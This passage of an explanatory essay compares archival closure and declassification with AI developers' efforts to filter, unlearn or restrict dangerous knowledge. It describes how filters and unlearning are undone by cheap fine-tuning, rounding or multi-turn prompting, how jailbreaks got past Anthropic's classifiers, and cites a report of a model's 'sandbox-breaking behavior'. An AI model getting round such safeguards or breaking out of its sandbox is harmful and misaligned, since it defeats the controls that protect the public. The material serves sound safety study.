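The US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop the article. The Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. *The Progressive* replied that the material was already public. Judge Robert Warren reasoned that even if some of it was, Morland had needed skill to recognise which pieces mattered and put them together. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and in March he barred its publication.

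The ban lasted about six months. During that time, an American Civil Liberties Union researcher found a report with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, then set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

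The government had drawn far more attention to the article by going to court, and had suggested that Morland was at least partly right. Bostrom later described this kind of effect as an attention hazard. The government had also stopped only one of the people who could assemble the pieces. But Warren had a point about the labour, because Morland's work took months and few readers would have repeated it. A capable model can do much of that searching and combining for anyone who asks, so information that was safe mainly because it was tedious to assemble becomes less safe.

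Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows American officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not. That association must itself meet the standard for classification. The government's instructions for applying the order require a note with the document explaining when the parts are classified together and when they are not.

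These conditions matter because the mosaic argument is easy to abuse. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen criticised courts for accepting it too readily. An agency can claim that some unknown enemy might combine almost any document with something else, and a judge can do little to check. A developer could use the same argument to justify removing most of chemistry from the training data. A requirement to identify the specific association, like the one in the compilation rule, would force the developer to say what the model might infer and why that would be dangerous.

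Applying such a rule to a corpus is harder. Officials classify a compilation that already exists, whereas a model compiles the information during training or while answering a question. A classifier that scores each document separately can't detect a relationship between two of them, so the developer would have to train the model and then test it for the association, for instance by asking it which country City 50337 is in.

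If the model had learned which city it was, it would be hard to find something to remove, because the clues are ordinary distances and any three well-chosen ones are enough in principle to identify the city. Removing 99% of a thousand distances would leave ten. Models currently need many more examples than the three that geometry requires, so heavy filtering might work, but it would also remove a lot of harmless geography.

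## Once knowledge has been left out or removed, does it stay out?

Nobody can recover a record once an archive has destroyed the only copy, but a document that a developer leaves out of a corpus usually survives elsewhere, and anyone with the model's weights may be able to teach the model its contents later. Removing something a model has already learned is even harder than keeping it out. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, much of what models seemed to have forgotten came back.

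### Unique records and copied text

Benedict (1984), in *Invitation to a Bonfire*, warned archivists not to discard records the way libraries discard books. A library can usually rely on another library to have a copy of a book it discards, but Benedict wrote of archives, "When a document is destroyed, it is gone forever."

Web text is more like the library book, but with many more copies. The corpus C4 comes from a snapshot of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl took in April 2019. Desai and colleagues think that snapshot is unlikely ever to be lost, because people have copied it so often. They add that a corpus could hold the only surviving copy of a page that its owner has deleted.

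Even withdrawing a whole corpus has limited effect. Academic researchers built BookCorpus, a collection of books, to train a model that compared sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and other developers used it too. Critics later said BookCorpus contained problematic material and probably infringed copyright. Its makers no longer distribute it, but other people still offer versions of it.

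The copyright complaint against The Pile concerned Books3, its subset of nearly 200,000 books. Taking the corpus off the web did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

Excluded knowledge can return in several ways. Someone can fine-tune the model on a surviving copy or paste the text into a question. The model may infer the missing facts from what remains, or a user can turn to another developer's model. Exclusion gives more protection when these routes take more effort.

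### Viral proteins

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues estimate what the first route requires. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters in these strings. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release the models with open weights.

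The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered models with models trained under four nested exclusions:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus closely related proteins from other organisms

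They trained only the unfiltered model and the two widest exclusions at the largest size.

Filtering made the models worse at guessing hidden letters in viral proteins and left their guesses about other proteins almost unchanged. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effects and measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the largest model, excluding all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral experiments. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The same filter lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins.

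The effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with language models. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations improved by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by 0.071 for the version trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

But the loss was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline at guessing hidden letters. The unfiltered model had performed best on that family, so its performance there had the most room to fall. Predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely changed. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how a filter affects a model's performance on any particular virus.

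In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on the models' ability to guess hidden letters was only about 1.6 times as large. Even with the widest filter, performance on non-viral proteins stayed close to normal.

The researchers then measured the computing cost of restoring the lost performance by fine-tuning. At $4 an hour for a leading AI chip, it was $47–79 for the largest model, about $15 for a model with 650 million weights, and about $1 for one with 150 million.

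The larger models learned faster but had more to catch up on, so they needed more data overall. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, by contrast, improved models needed less of the missing material. Which result holds probably depends on the subject and the kind of model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original models of this type. Longer training would probably have widened the gap. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate that ability from the test results.

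### Hard to undo, but cheap

Researchers often describe filtering as the most durable safeguard available for open-weight models. That is a comparison with other safeguards, so the $80 figure doesn't contradict it. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training or unlearning at negligible cost. If that costs ten cents and undoing a filter takes 500 times as much computing, the filter is far more durable but still costs only $50 to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack costs about that much.

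Restoring a missing subject takes far less computation than the original training. Pretraining the largest protein model took about 5,700 billion billion operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Restoring its performance on viral proteins took 14–24 billion billion, or less than half of 1% of that. At the same prices, the original training would have cost about $19,000. The developer has already paid for nearly all the training the model needs, so whoever restores the missing subject pays only for the remainder.

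These estimates leave out skilled labour and the cost of finding suitable data. Data on viral proteins costs almost nothing, because public databases hold most of it. O'Brien and colleagues expected good training material on their subject to be harder to get. A filter is therefore more durable when the material it removes is hard to find elsewhere, and the developer usually can't control how available that material is.

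### Cutting knowledge out of a trained model

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, state the aim in symbols. Suppose a training procedure *A* has produced a model *M* from a corpus. Call the material to be forgotten *D*<sub>f</sub> and everything else *D*<sub>r</sub>. An unlearning procedure *U* should give:

*U*(*M*, *D*<sub>f</sub>) ≈ *A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>)

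The right-hand side is the model the developer would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted material. Researchers call this retraining the "gold standard", but it is usually too expensive to do for each request.

Developers can't remove what a model learned from a document by deleting particular weights, because each weight contributes to predictions on many subjects and no document is stored in its own set of weights. They can plan for removal by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, then retraining only the affected part. But they have to decide to do this before training begins, and it is expensive for large models.

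Most methods therefore adjust the finished model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. On its own this can damage the whole model, so developers usually add a second goal:

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub>(*D*<sub>f</sub>) + λ*L*<sub>retain</sub>(*D*<sub>r</sub>)

The procedure minimises *L*. The first term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and the second is small when the model stays good at everything else. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Other methods train the model to disfavour the original answers, teach it random ones, or scramble its internal processing of the subject.

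*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that even perfect removal of data may not remove an ability. Its example is CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in the training data only in people's personal photographs, but the model could still draw him. A developer could remove everything related to a character, but for Spider-Man that might mean removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

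An output filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so the system as a whole still contains the knowledge even if the image model doesn't.

### How forgotten material comes back

Xu and colleagues tested six unlearning methods for making a model with 6 billion weights forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. The model's accuracy on this material started at 78.9%. One version of gradient ascent reduced it to 66–71%, depending on the settings. A single round of training on the same material raised accuracy back to about 77%.

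That result alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, since the same training would also teach the material to a model that had never seen it. Training on other material also restored some of the lost performance, though more slowly, which is stronger evidence. The researchers also measured activity inside the models and found that the original patterns often remained largely intact when the answers had changed.

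Requests to remove data usually arrive one after another, so Xu and colleagues also applied up to 100 in succession. Some models became much worse at everything. In many of those cases, brief retraining restored both the forgotten material and the general abilities, and in others it restored neither. The researchers found one case that seemed to achieve what a developer wants, which is to remove the material permanently and keep everything else.

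Developers normally compress a model before release by rounding its weights, which can undo unlearning without anyone intending it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied a common format that stores each weight as one of 16 values, scaled to suit that part of the model. In a model with 8 billion weights, neighbouring values were at least about 0.00084 apart, while unlearning typically changed a weight by only a few millionths. Rounding therefore usually gives such a weight the same value it would have had without unlearning.

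The changes are small because a developer can alter a model only so much before it gets worse at other subjects. Suppose the total permitted change is *T*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the developer spreads it evenly over *N* weights, each one changes by:

*T* / √*N*

Sadhu and colleagues estimated that when the change was spread across all 8 billion weights, the change to each weight was about 380 times too small to survive rounding. To make each weight's change 380 times larger, the developer would have to alter only 1/380² as many weights, or about 56,000. Changing 56,000 weights at random would damage the model, so the developer also has to find the right ones.

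Their own method looks for the parts of the model most responsible for the unwanted answers, about 3% of the weights, and enlarges any change there that is too small to survive rounding. After this, rounding the weights no longer restored the model's answers to questions about hazardous biology. But rounding is a much milder test than deliberate retraining.

Knowledge can also return during a conversation. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that models often recovered apparently forgotten knowledge when they had a chance to correct themselves or when earlier dialogue supplied context. Stronger unlearning seemed to help, but it often made the models' behaviour rigid without erasing the knowledge. A developer who tests an unlearned model only with single questions will therefore tend to overestimate how much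 it has forgotten.

### Reappraisal in the archive

An archivist who decides that the archive should not have kept a record can find it in the catalogue and take it off the shelf without changing the records around it. Archivists have mostly argued about whether they should do this.

Rapport (1981) said in *No Grandfather Clause* that every public archive held records it would refuse if offered them today. His main example was 400 feet of files from the General Counsel of the US Railroad Administration, which ran the railways during the First World War. The National Archives took them in a hurry because the agency was about to lose its offices, and put off judging their value. More than forty years later, Rapport sampled the files, found none worth keeping, and recommended destroying them all. Storing them in the main building would have cost at least $4,000 a year.

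Rapport proposed reappraising everything every 20 to 30 years. Anyone who wanted to keep a record would have to justify it. Archivists would ask whether they would accept the record today, whether anyone with a serious purpose could reasonably be expected to want it, and how badly scholarship would suffer if they were wrong. Because destruction is final, he suggested a review panel and perhaps an ombudsman to argue for keeping records marked for destruction.

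Benedict replied that this would only replace one archivist's opinion with another's. Past use was also a poor guide, since the historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie based *Montaillou*, his celebrated study of a medieval village, on records that archivists judging by use would have destroyed centuries earlier. Powell writes in *Archival Reappraisal* that many American archivists also feared that Rapport's criteria would eliminate records merely because few researchers had asked for them.

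Rapport conceded another objection, that a record has to survive every review but can be destroyed by one. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly destroying a valuable series, the chance of losing it over ten reviews would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The opposite is true for AI, where knowledge is available if even one open-weight model has it.

Benedict still accepted reappraisal in a crisis, or when new records made old ones redundant. The profession has since moved towards Rapport's position. In a 2017 survey of archives in the United States and Canada, run by Huggard and Jackson (*Practices in Progress*, 2019), 268 of 323 respondents said they had reappraised or deaccessioned material at their current institution. Huggard and Jackson acknowledged that archives with experience of the practice may have been more likely to respond.

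The Society of American Archivists' *Guidelines for Reappraisal and Deaccessioning* (2017) list heavy restriction, for reasons such as privacy or security, among the characteristics that collections under review often share. Closing a record can therefore make its later removal more likely. Another archive may take the removed material, so it isn't necessarily destroyed.

### Orders to delete a model

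Regulators have sometimes avoided the difficulty of removing data from a model by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes this remedy, algorithmic disgorgement, as the enforced deletion of algorithms developed with illegally collected data.

A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete customers' photos and the models it had developed with them. The FTC alleged that the company had used the photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted by LexBlog, argued that the FTC should "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" with unlawfully collected images. Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues, in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure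 for AI*, took the case as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to have a model scrapped.

Deleting every copy of a model's weights is the nearest thing in AI to burning a unique record. It works if the company has kept the weights to itself, but not if other people have already downloaded them. It also makes little difference to what AI in general can do, since other companies still had facial recognition models after Everalbum deleted its own. Deletion is still a reasonable punishment, because the aim is to stop a company profiting from what it did.

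Deleting the model is a suitable remedy for a narrow model built mostly from unlawful data. It is much harder to justify for a general language model, because the unlawful material may be a tiny part of the training data and deleting the model would also destroy everything else it had learned.

The FTC also seems to have become less keen on it. Law360 reported in 2026 that Commissioner Mark Meador had said all options remained open, but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data handling. The settlement did not require them to delete anything.

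### Erasure requests in Europe

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation delete personal data about them. A training dataset that a company still holds can contain such data, but it is less clear whether a model's weights do. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often assume Article 17 covers trained models, although lawyers are still debating the point. They think the law would have to be read in an extreme way to require deleting a whole model because one person asked.

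European regulators have started from different positions. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data. On that view, people can't demand that their data be erased from the model itself, but they can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter line that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract the data, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant. If a model was trained unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete the offending part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer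 to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as the measure is proportionate.

The opinion also says that, after training, developers can reduce the effect on people with techniques "that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". The difference between removal and suppression matters to the person concerned, because suppressed data may still be in the weights.

In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who had asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could suppress it by blocking answers to questions containing the person's name, but that this would also block everything else about them.

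A developer can instead collect erasure requests and leave those people's data out when it trains its next model. This does remove the data, but only after a delay, and the older model may remain in use. It also doesn't guarantee that the new model's answers will reveal nothing about those people. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without someone's records might still infer something about their health from similar people's records and details in a user's question.

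An objection made before training avoids most of these difficulties, because the developer only has to leave the data out. In 2025 Meta told European users that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, and gave them a form for objecting. Someone who objected in time could keep their own posts out of the training data, but not what other people had written about them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has a section on the right to object.

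## Can knowledge be open to some users and closed to others?

Removing a subject from a model keeps it from everyone, including vaccine researchers and the engineers who protect hospital networks. Archivists can usually avoid this, because they can keep a record and control who reads it. AI developers are trying to do something similar with what a model knows. They can put barriers at the model's output, inside the model or around the data it learns from, and some are much easier to get past than others.

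### How archives close records

British government departments must transfer the records they have chosen to preserve by the time those records are 20 years old, when most of them become public. Parliament set the period at 50 years in 1958, then cut it to 30 in 1967 and to 20 in 2010. A department that wants to keep a record closed for longer must show that an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies.

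The US National Archives opens census forms after 72 years, so it released the 1950 forms in April 2022. A fixed period saves work because nobody has to read each form to decide when it can open. It is also crude, since many people who were children in 1950 were still alive when their families' answers became public.

Donors of private papers often set their own conditions for access. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep each one closed until the speaker died. In 2011 American prosecutors demanded some of the tapes on behalf of British police, and the courts made the college hand over part of the collection. A closed record still exists, so a court can order its release.

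Security classification allows some people to read a document and keeps it from others. American officials mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do. A reader needs clearance at that level and a reason to see the particular document. Under Executive Order 13526, records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can claim exemptions, but very few kinds of information, such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified for more than 50 years.

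The automatic rule creates a lot of work because agencies review old files to find what they want to exempt. In 1998 Congress also required a page-by-page search for nuclear weapons information in any records likely to contain it. By the end of 2009, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages, and President Obama gave officials four years to deal with it. At two minutes a page, reading it all would take more than 13 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,400 people.

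When sensitivity reviewers black out passages and release the rest, readers can sometimes recover the hidden words. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages, and reporters revealed the text underneath by copying and pasting it. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published documents that the government released twice with different passages blacked out. Anyone with both copies could read most or all of the text.

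Supervised access is another option. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential data in secure research centres. The researchers swear to protect the data for life, and staff check their results before anything leaves the centre.

Decisions to open or close a record can change. Readers can appeal against a closure, which makes officials look at that record again. Archives can also close an open record, though this does little about existing copies. By 2006, American agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 records from public use at the National Archives, and historians already had copies of some. Government auditors checked a sample and found that about a quarter of those records clearly should not have been classified.

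### One model with two levels of access

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards on some subjects. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers.

Fable's barrier is a set of classifiers that check for dangerous requests. When one flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic expected them to flag a request in fewer than 5% of sessions.

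At first, the biology classifier diverted most requests about biology or chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons would be enough. In one test, its Mythos models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Doctors use this kind of virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

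For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed scheme when it restored Fable after a suspension. It divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Fable 5's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Building exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until there are better ways to limit access to trusted people |
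| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other widely available models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the low-risk class a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block some harmless work to catch more dangerous work. Archivists make a similar trade-off when they close a whole series because a few of its files are sensitive.

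The scheme also considers what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees little reason to block it from finding flaws that they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been a severe failure if someone had tricked a model into revealing the flaw before then, but it would not matter today because every scanner can detect it.

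### Getting past the classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get around a model's safeguards. Before the June release, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

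Within weeks, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. They returned at the start of July. A new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

That is a good rate for a single request, but an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred suspicious requests from one account should attract attention. Detecting repeated attempts is one reason Anthropic keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days by default. Archives that supervise their reading rooms also rely on both preventing misuse and noticing it.

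The classifiers have become less restrictive since then. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The company said around the same time that Fable would still block professional biology and drug development questions, so scientists who needed such help had to use Anthropic's weaker Opus models.

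Version 5.2 of both models came out on 9 November 2026 with the same arrangement. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology ones. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. The company says the safeguards are as strong as before. That could be true if the classifiers have become more accurate, but the drop in blocks can't confirm it, because a weaker filter would also block less.

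Most users probably lose little from Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The difference is much larger for someone planning a cyberattack. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks, while Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place, had completed 24.4% of the challenges in Anthropic's earlier tests. This comparison is rough because the challenges may have changed between the two tests.

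### Who can have the fuller version

Organisations can apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cyber programme has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
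|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team access must show that it does offensive security work. For instance, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two testers with professional certificates, a year of business registration and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

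Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. Clearance for cyber work also does not loosen the restrictions on biology. Similarly, a clearance for classified documents does not entitle its holder to read everything at that level.

Anthropic also limits what approved organisations can pass on. A security firm can get permission to use the model for clients, but in an approved managed service the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The clients can't query the model or see its raw answers. Similarly, the public can read the findings from the Census Bureau's research centres but not the confidential data.

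Other developers and researchers also favour checking the user. OpenAI asks biology researchers for proof of identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out an approach for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that checks on content are badly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do and a new threat may not resemble anything on a list. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. In the first tier, research institutions would vouch for their own scientists.

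Vetting is weakest against a trusted person who means harm. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check on identity, employer and purpose.

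### Putting a subject in a separate part of the model

A classifier leaves the dangerous ability in the model it guards. The safest alternative is to train a separate model for each group of users and filter out whatever that group should not have, but each model needs its own expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method meant to get the same result from a single run. GRAM builds on earlier work, including *Beyond Data Filtering*, that steers chosen knowledge into a removable part of a model.

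Most language models consist of a stack of layers, and each layer includes a block of weights that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds several much smaller blocks, called modules, beside it. The main experiment with real text used four modules, each a tenth as wide as the core. They covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

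Training then works as follows:

1. The developer labels each piece of text as general or as belonging to one of the four subjects.
2. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module run together, and the other modules stay off.
3. Training always updates the virology module. It updates the core only some of the time, in this experiment with a probability of one half.
4. When the model reads general text, training always updates the core. Occasionally a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
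5. After training, the operator turns on the modules that a particular user may have and leaves the rest off.

The output of a layer is the sum of whatever is running:

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

Here *h* stands for the numbers entering the layer, and each *m* is a switch, set to 1 if the user may access that subject and to 0 if not. The operator sets the switches outside the conversation, so a user can't turn on a module by asking a clever question.

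Choosing the probability in step 3 requires a compromise. If training never updated the core on virology, the core would learn less about the subject, but the module would have to supply more of that knowledge alone, and cleared users might get a worse model. Updating the core more often helps cleared users, but the model then keeps more knowledge of virology when the module is off.

### How well the modules worked

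Roland and colleagues measured success by comparing their model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means their model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model with a perfect barrier would score at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on forbidden ones.

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories and a model of 26 million weights, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. With the module for alien-encounter stories on and the module for deadline stories off, GRAM scored 0.99 on the first topic and 0.61 on the second. A separate model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, so GRAM removed slightly more knowledge of the topic than filtering did. GRAM's score was still far above 0 because a model that can predict one kind of children's story can predict much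 of another.

The models in the experiment with real text had 800 million weights, and each restricted subject made up only about 0.25% of the training data. GRAM did about as well as filtering at keeping and removing subjects. The researchers then withheld half of the labels, as might happen if a classifier missed many documents. Filtering got much worse, scoring 0.85 on forbidden subjects (lower is better), while GRAM scored 0.60. The researchers suspect that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. If so, GRAM would work better than filtering when a developer's classifier is poor.

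The fivefold saving comes from comparing five kinds of access: general knowledge alone, or general knowledge plus one of the four subjects. Filtering needs five training runs for these, while GRAM needs one. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so the same model offers 16 combinations. Performance on permitted subjects held up when several modules were on together, although they had never been on together during training.

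Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed more from larger models, as other studies of filtering had found. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result on the permitted subject at 5 billion weights did not fit with the others.

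Roland and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens from a forbidden subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method applied after training. But the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say that someone with more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the missing ability.

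Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether it holds in models as large as the leading ones. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Where a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them with any arrangement of modules.

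The researchers also tested an alternative to GRAM, in which they trained a core model on general text only and then added a small adapter, a set of extra weights, for each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM on most measures, but it got worse when several adapters ran at once and did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. A developer who needs only one subject at a time and has good labels might prefer this method, because it leaves the first stage of training unchanged.

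### A locked room in an unlocked building

A developer can also add a restricted part to a finished model. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) did this with two existing models that send each token to a few of many small internal networks, called experts. They froze the original model and trained a private set of experts to use software tools. Only requests with valid authorisation could reach the private experts. If the authorisation was missing or malformed, the system treated the user as uncleared.

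The private experts never ran for an uncleared request in 64 tests, which included false claims of authority and attempts to reuse a cleared user's stored data. Parts of a conventional adapter that was supposed to switch off still ran 1,225 times when access was denied.

But the experiment shows only that the private part stayed off. Huang and Singh stress that the public part may already have the same ability. On one test of tool use, the private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another they made almost no difference, with a rate of 14.4% with them and 15.0% for the public model. Adding private experts restricts access to whatever the developer puts in them, but does nothing about dangerous material already in the public part. GRAM is better suited to such material because it separates subjects from the start of training.

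### Grading the data

A developer who never obtains dangerous data does not have to guard what a model would have learned from it. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, James Black and colleagues proposed in *Science* that scientists grade biological data by how much it could help an AI model with dangerous work. They called the grades Biosecurity Data Levels, after the biosafety levels that set the precautions a laboratory must take.

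Biological data would fall into five levels, from 0 to 4, with most at level 0 and open to everyone. Controls would be stricter for data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect traits such as how easily it spreads between people or escapes immunity. Researchers would have to verify their identity before using restricted data, and might have to analyse the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment, as they do with confidential census data.

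The proposal mainly targets new data, which makes sense because so many viral sequences are already public that Maiwald and colleagues could undo their filters with few resources. Experiments that measure the effects of particular mutations are slower and more expensive to repeat, so restricting their results could make a filter much harder to undo.

Biologists already use graded access for other reasons. GISAID, the main database for sharing flu and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and agree not to redistribute the data. It handled millions of sequences during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests that registration need not prevent large-scale sharing. But some scientists complained that GISAID had cut off their access without a proper explanation, and the resulting delay could be harmful during an outbreak.

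In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to summary statistics from genetic studies, after researchers showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person had taken part. Ten years later it reopened access to most of them because it had decided that the benefits of sharing outweighed the risk. A system of data levels would also need to allow restrictions to be added and removed.

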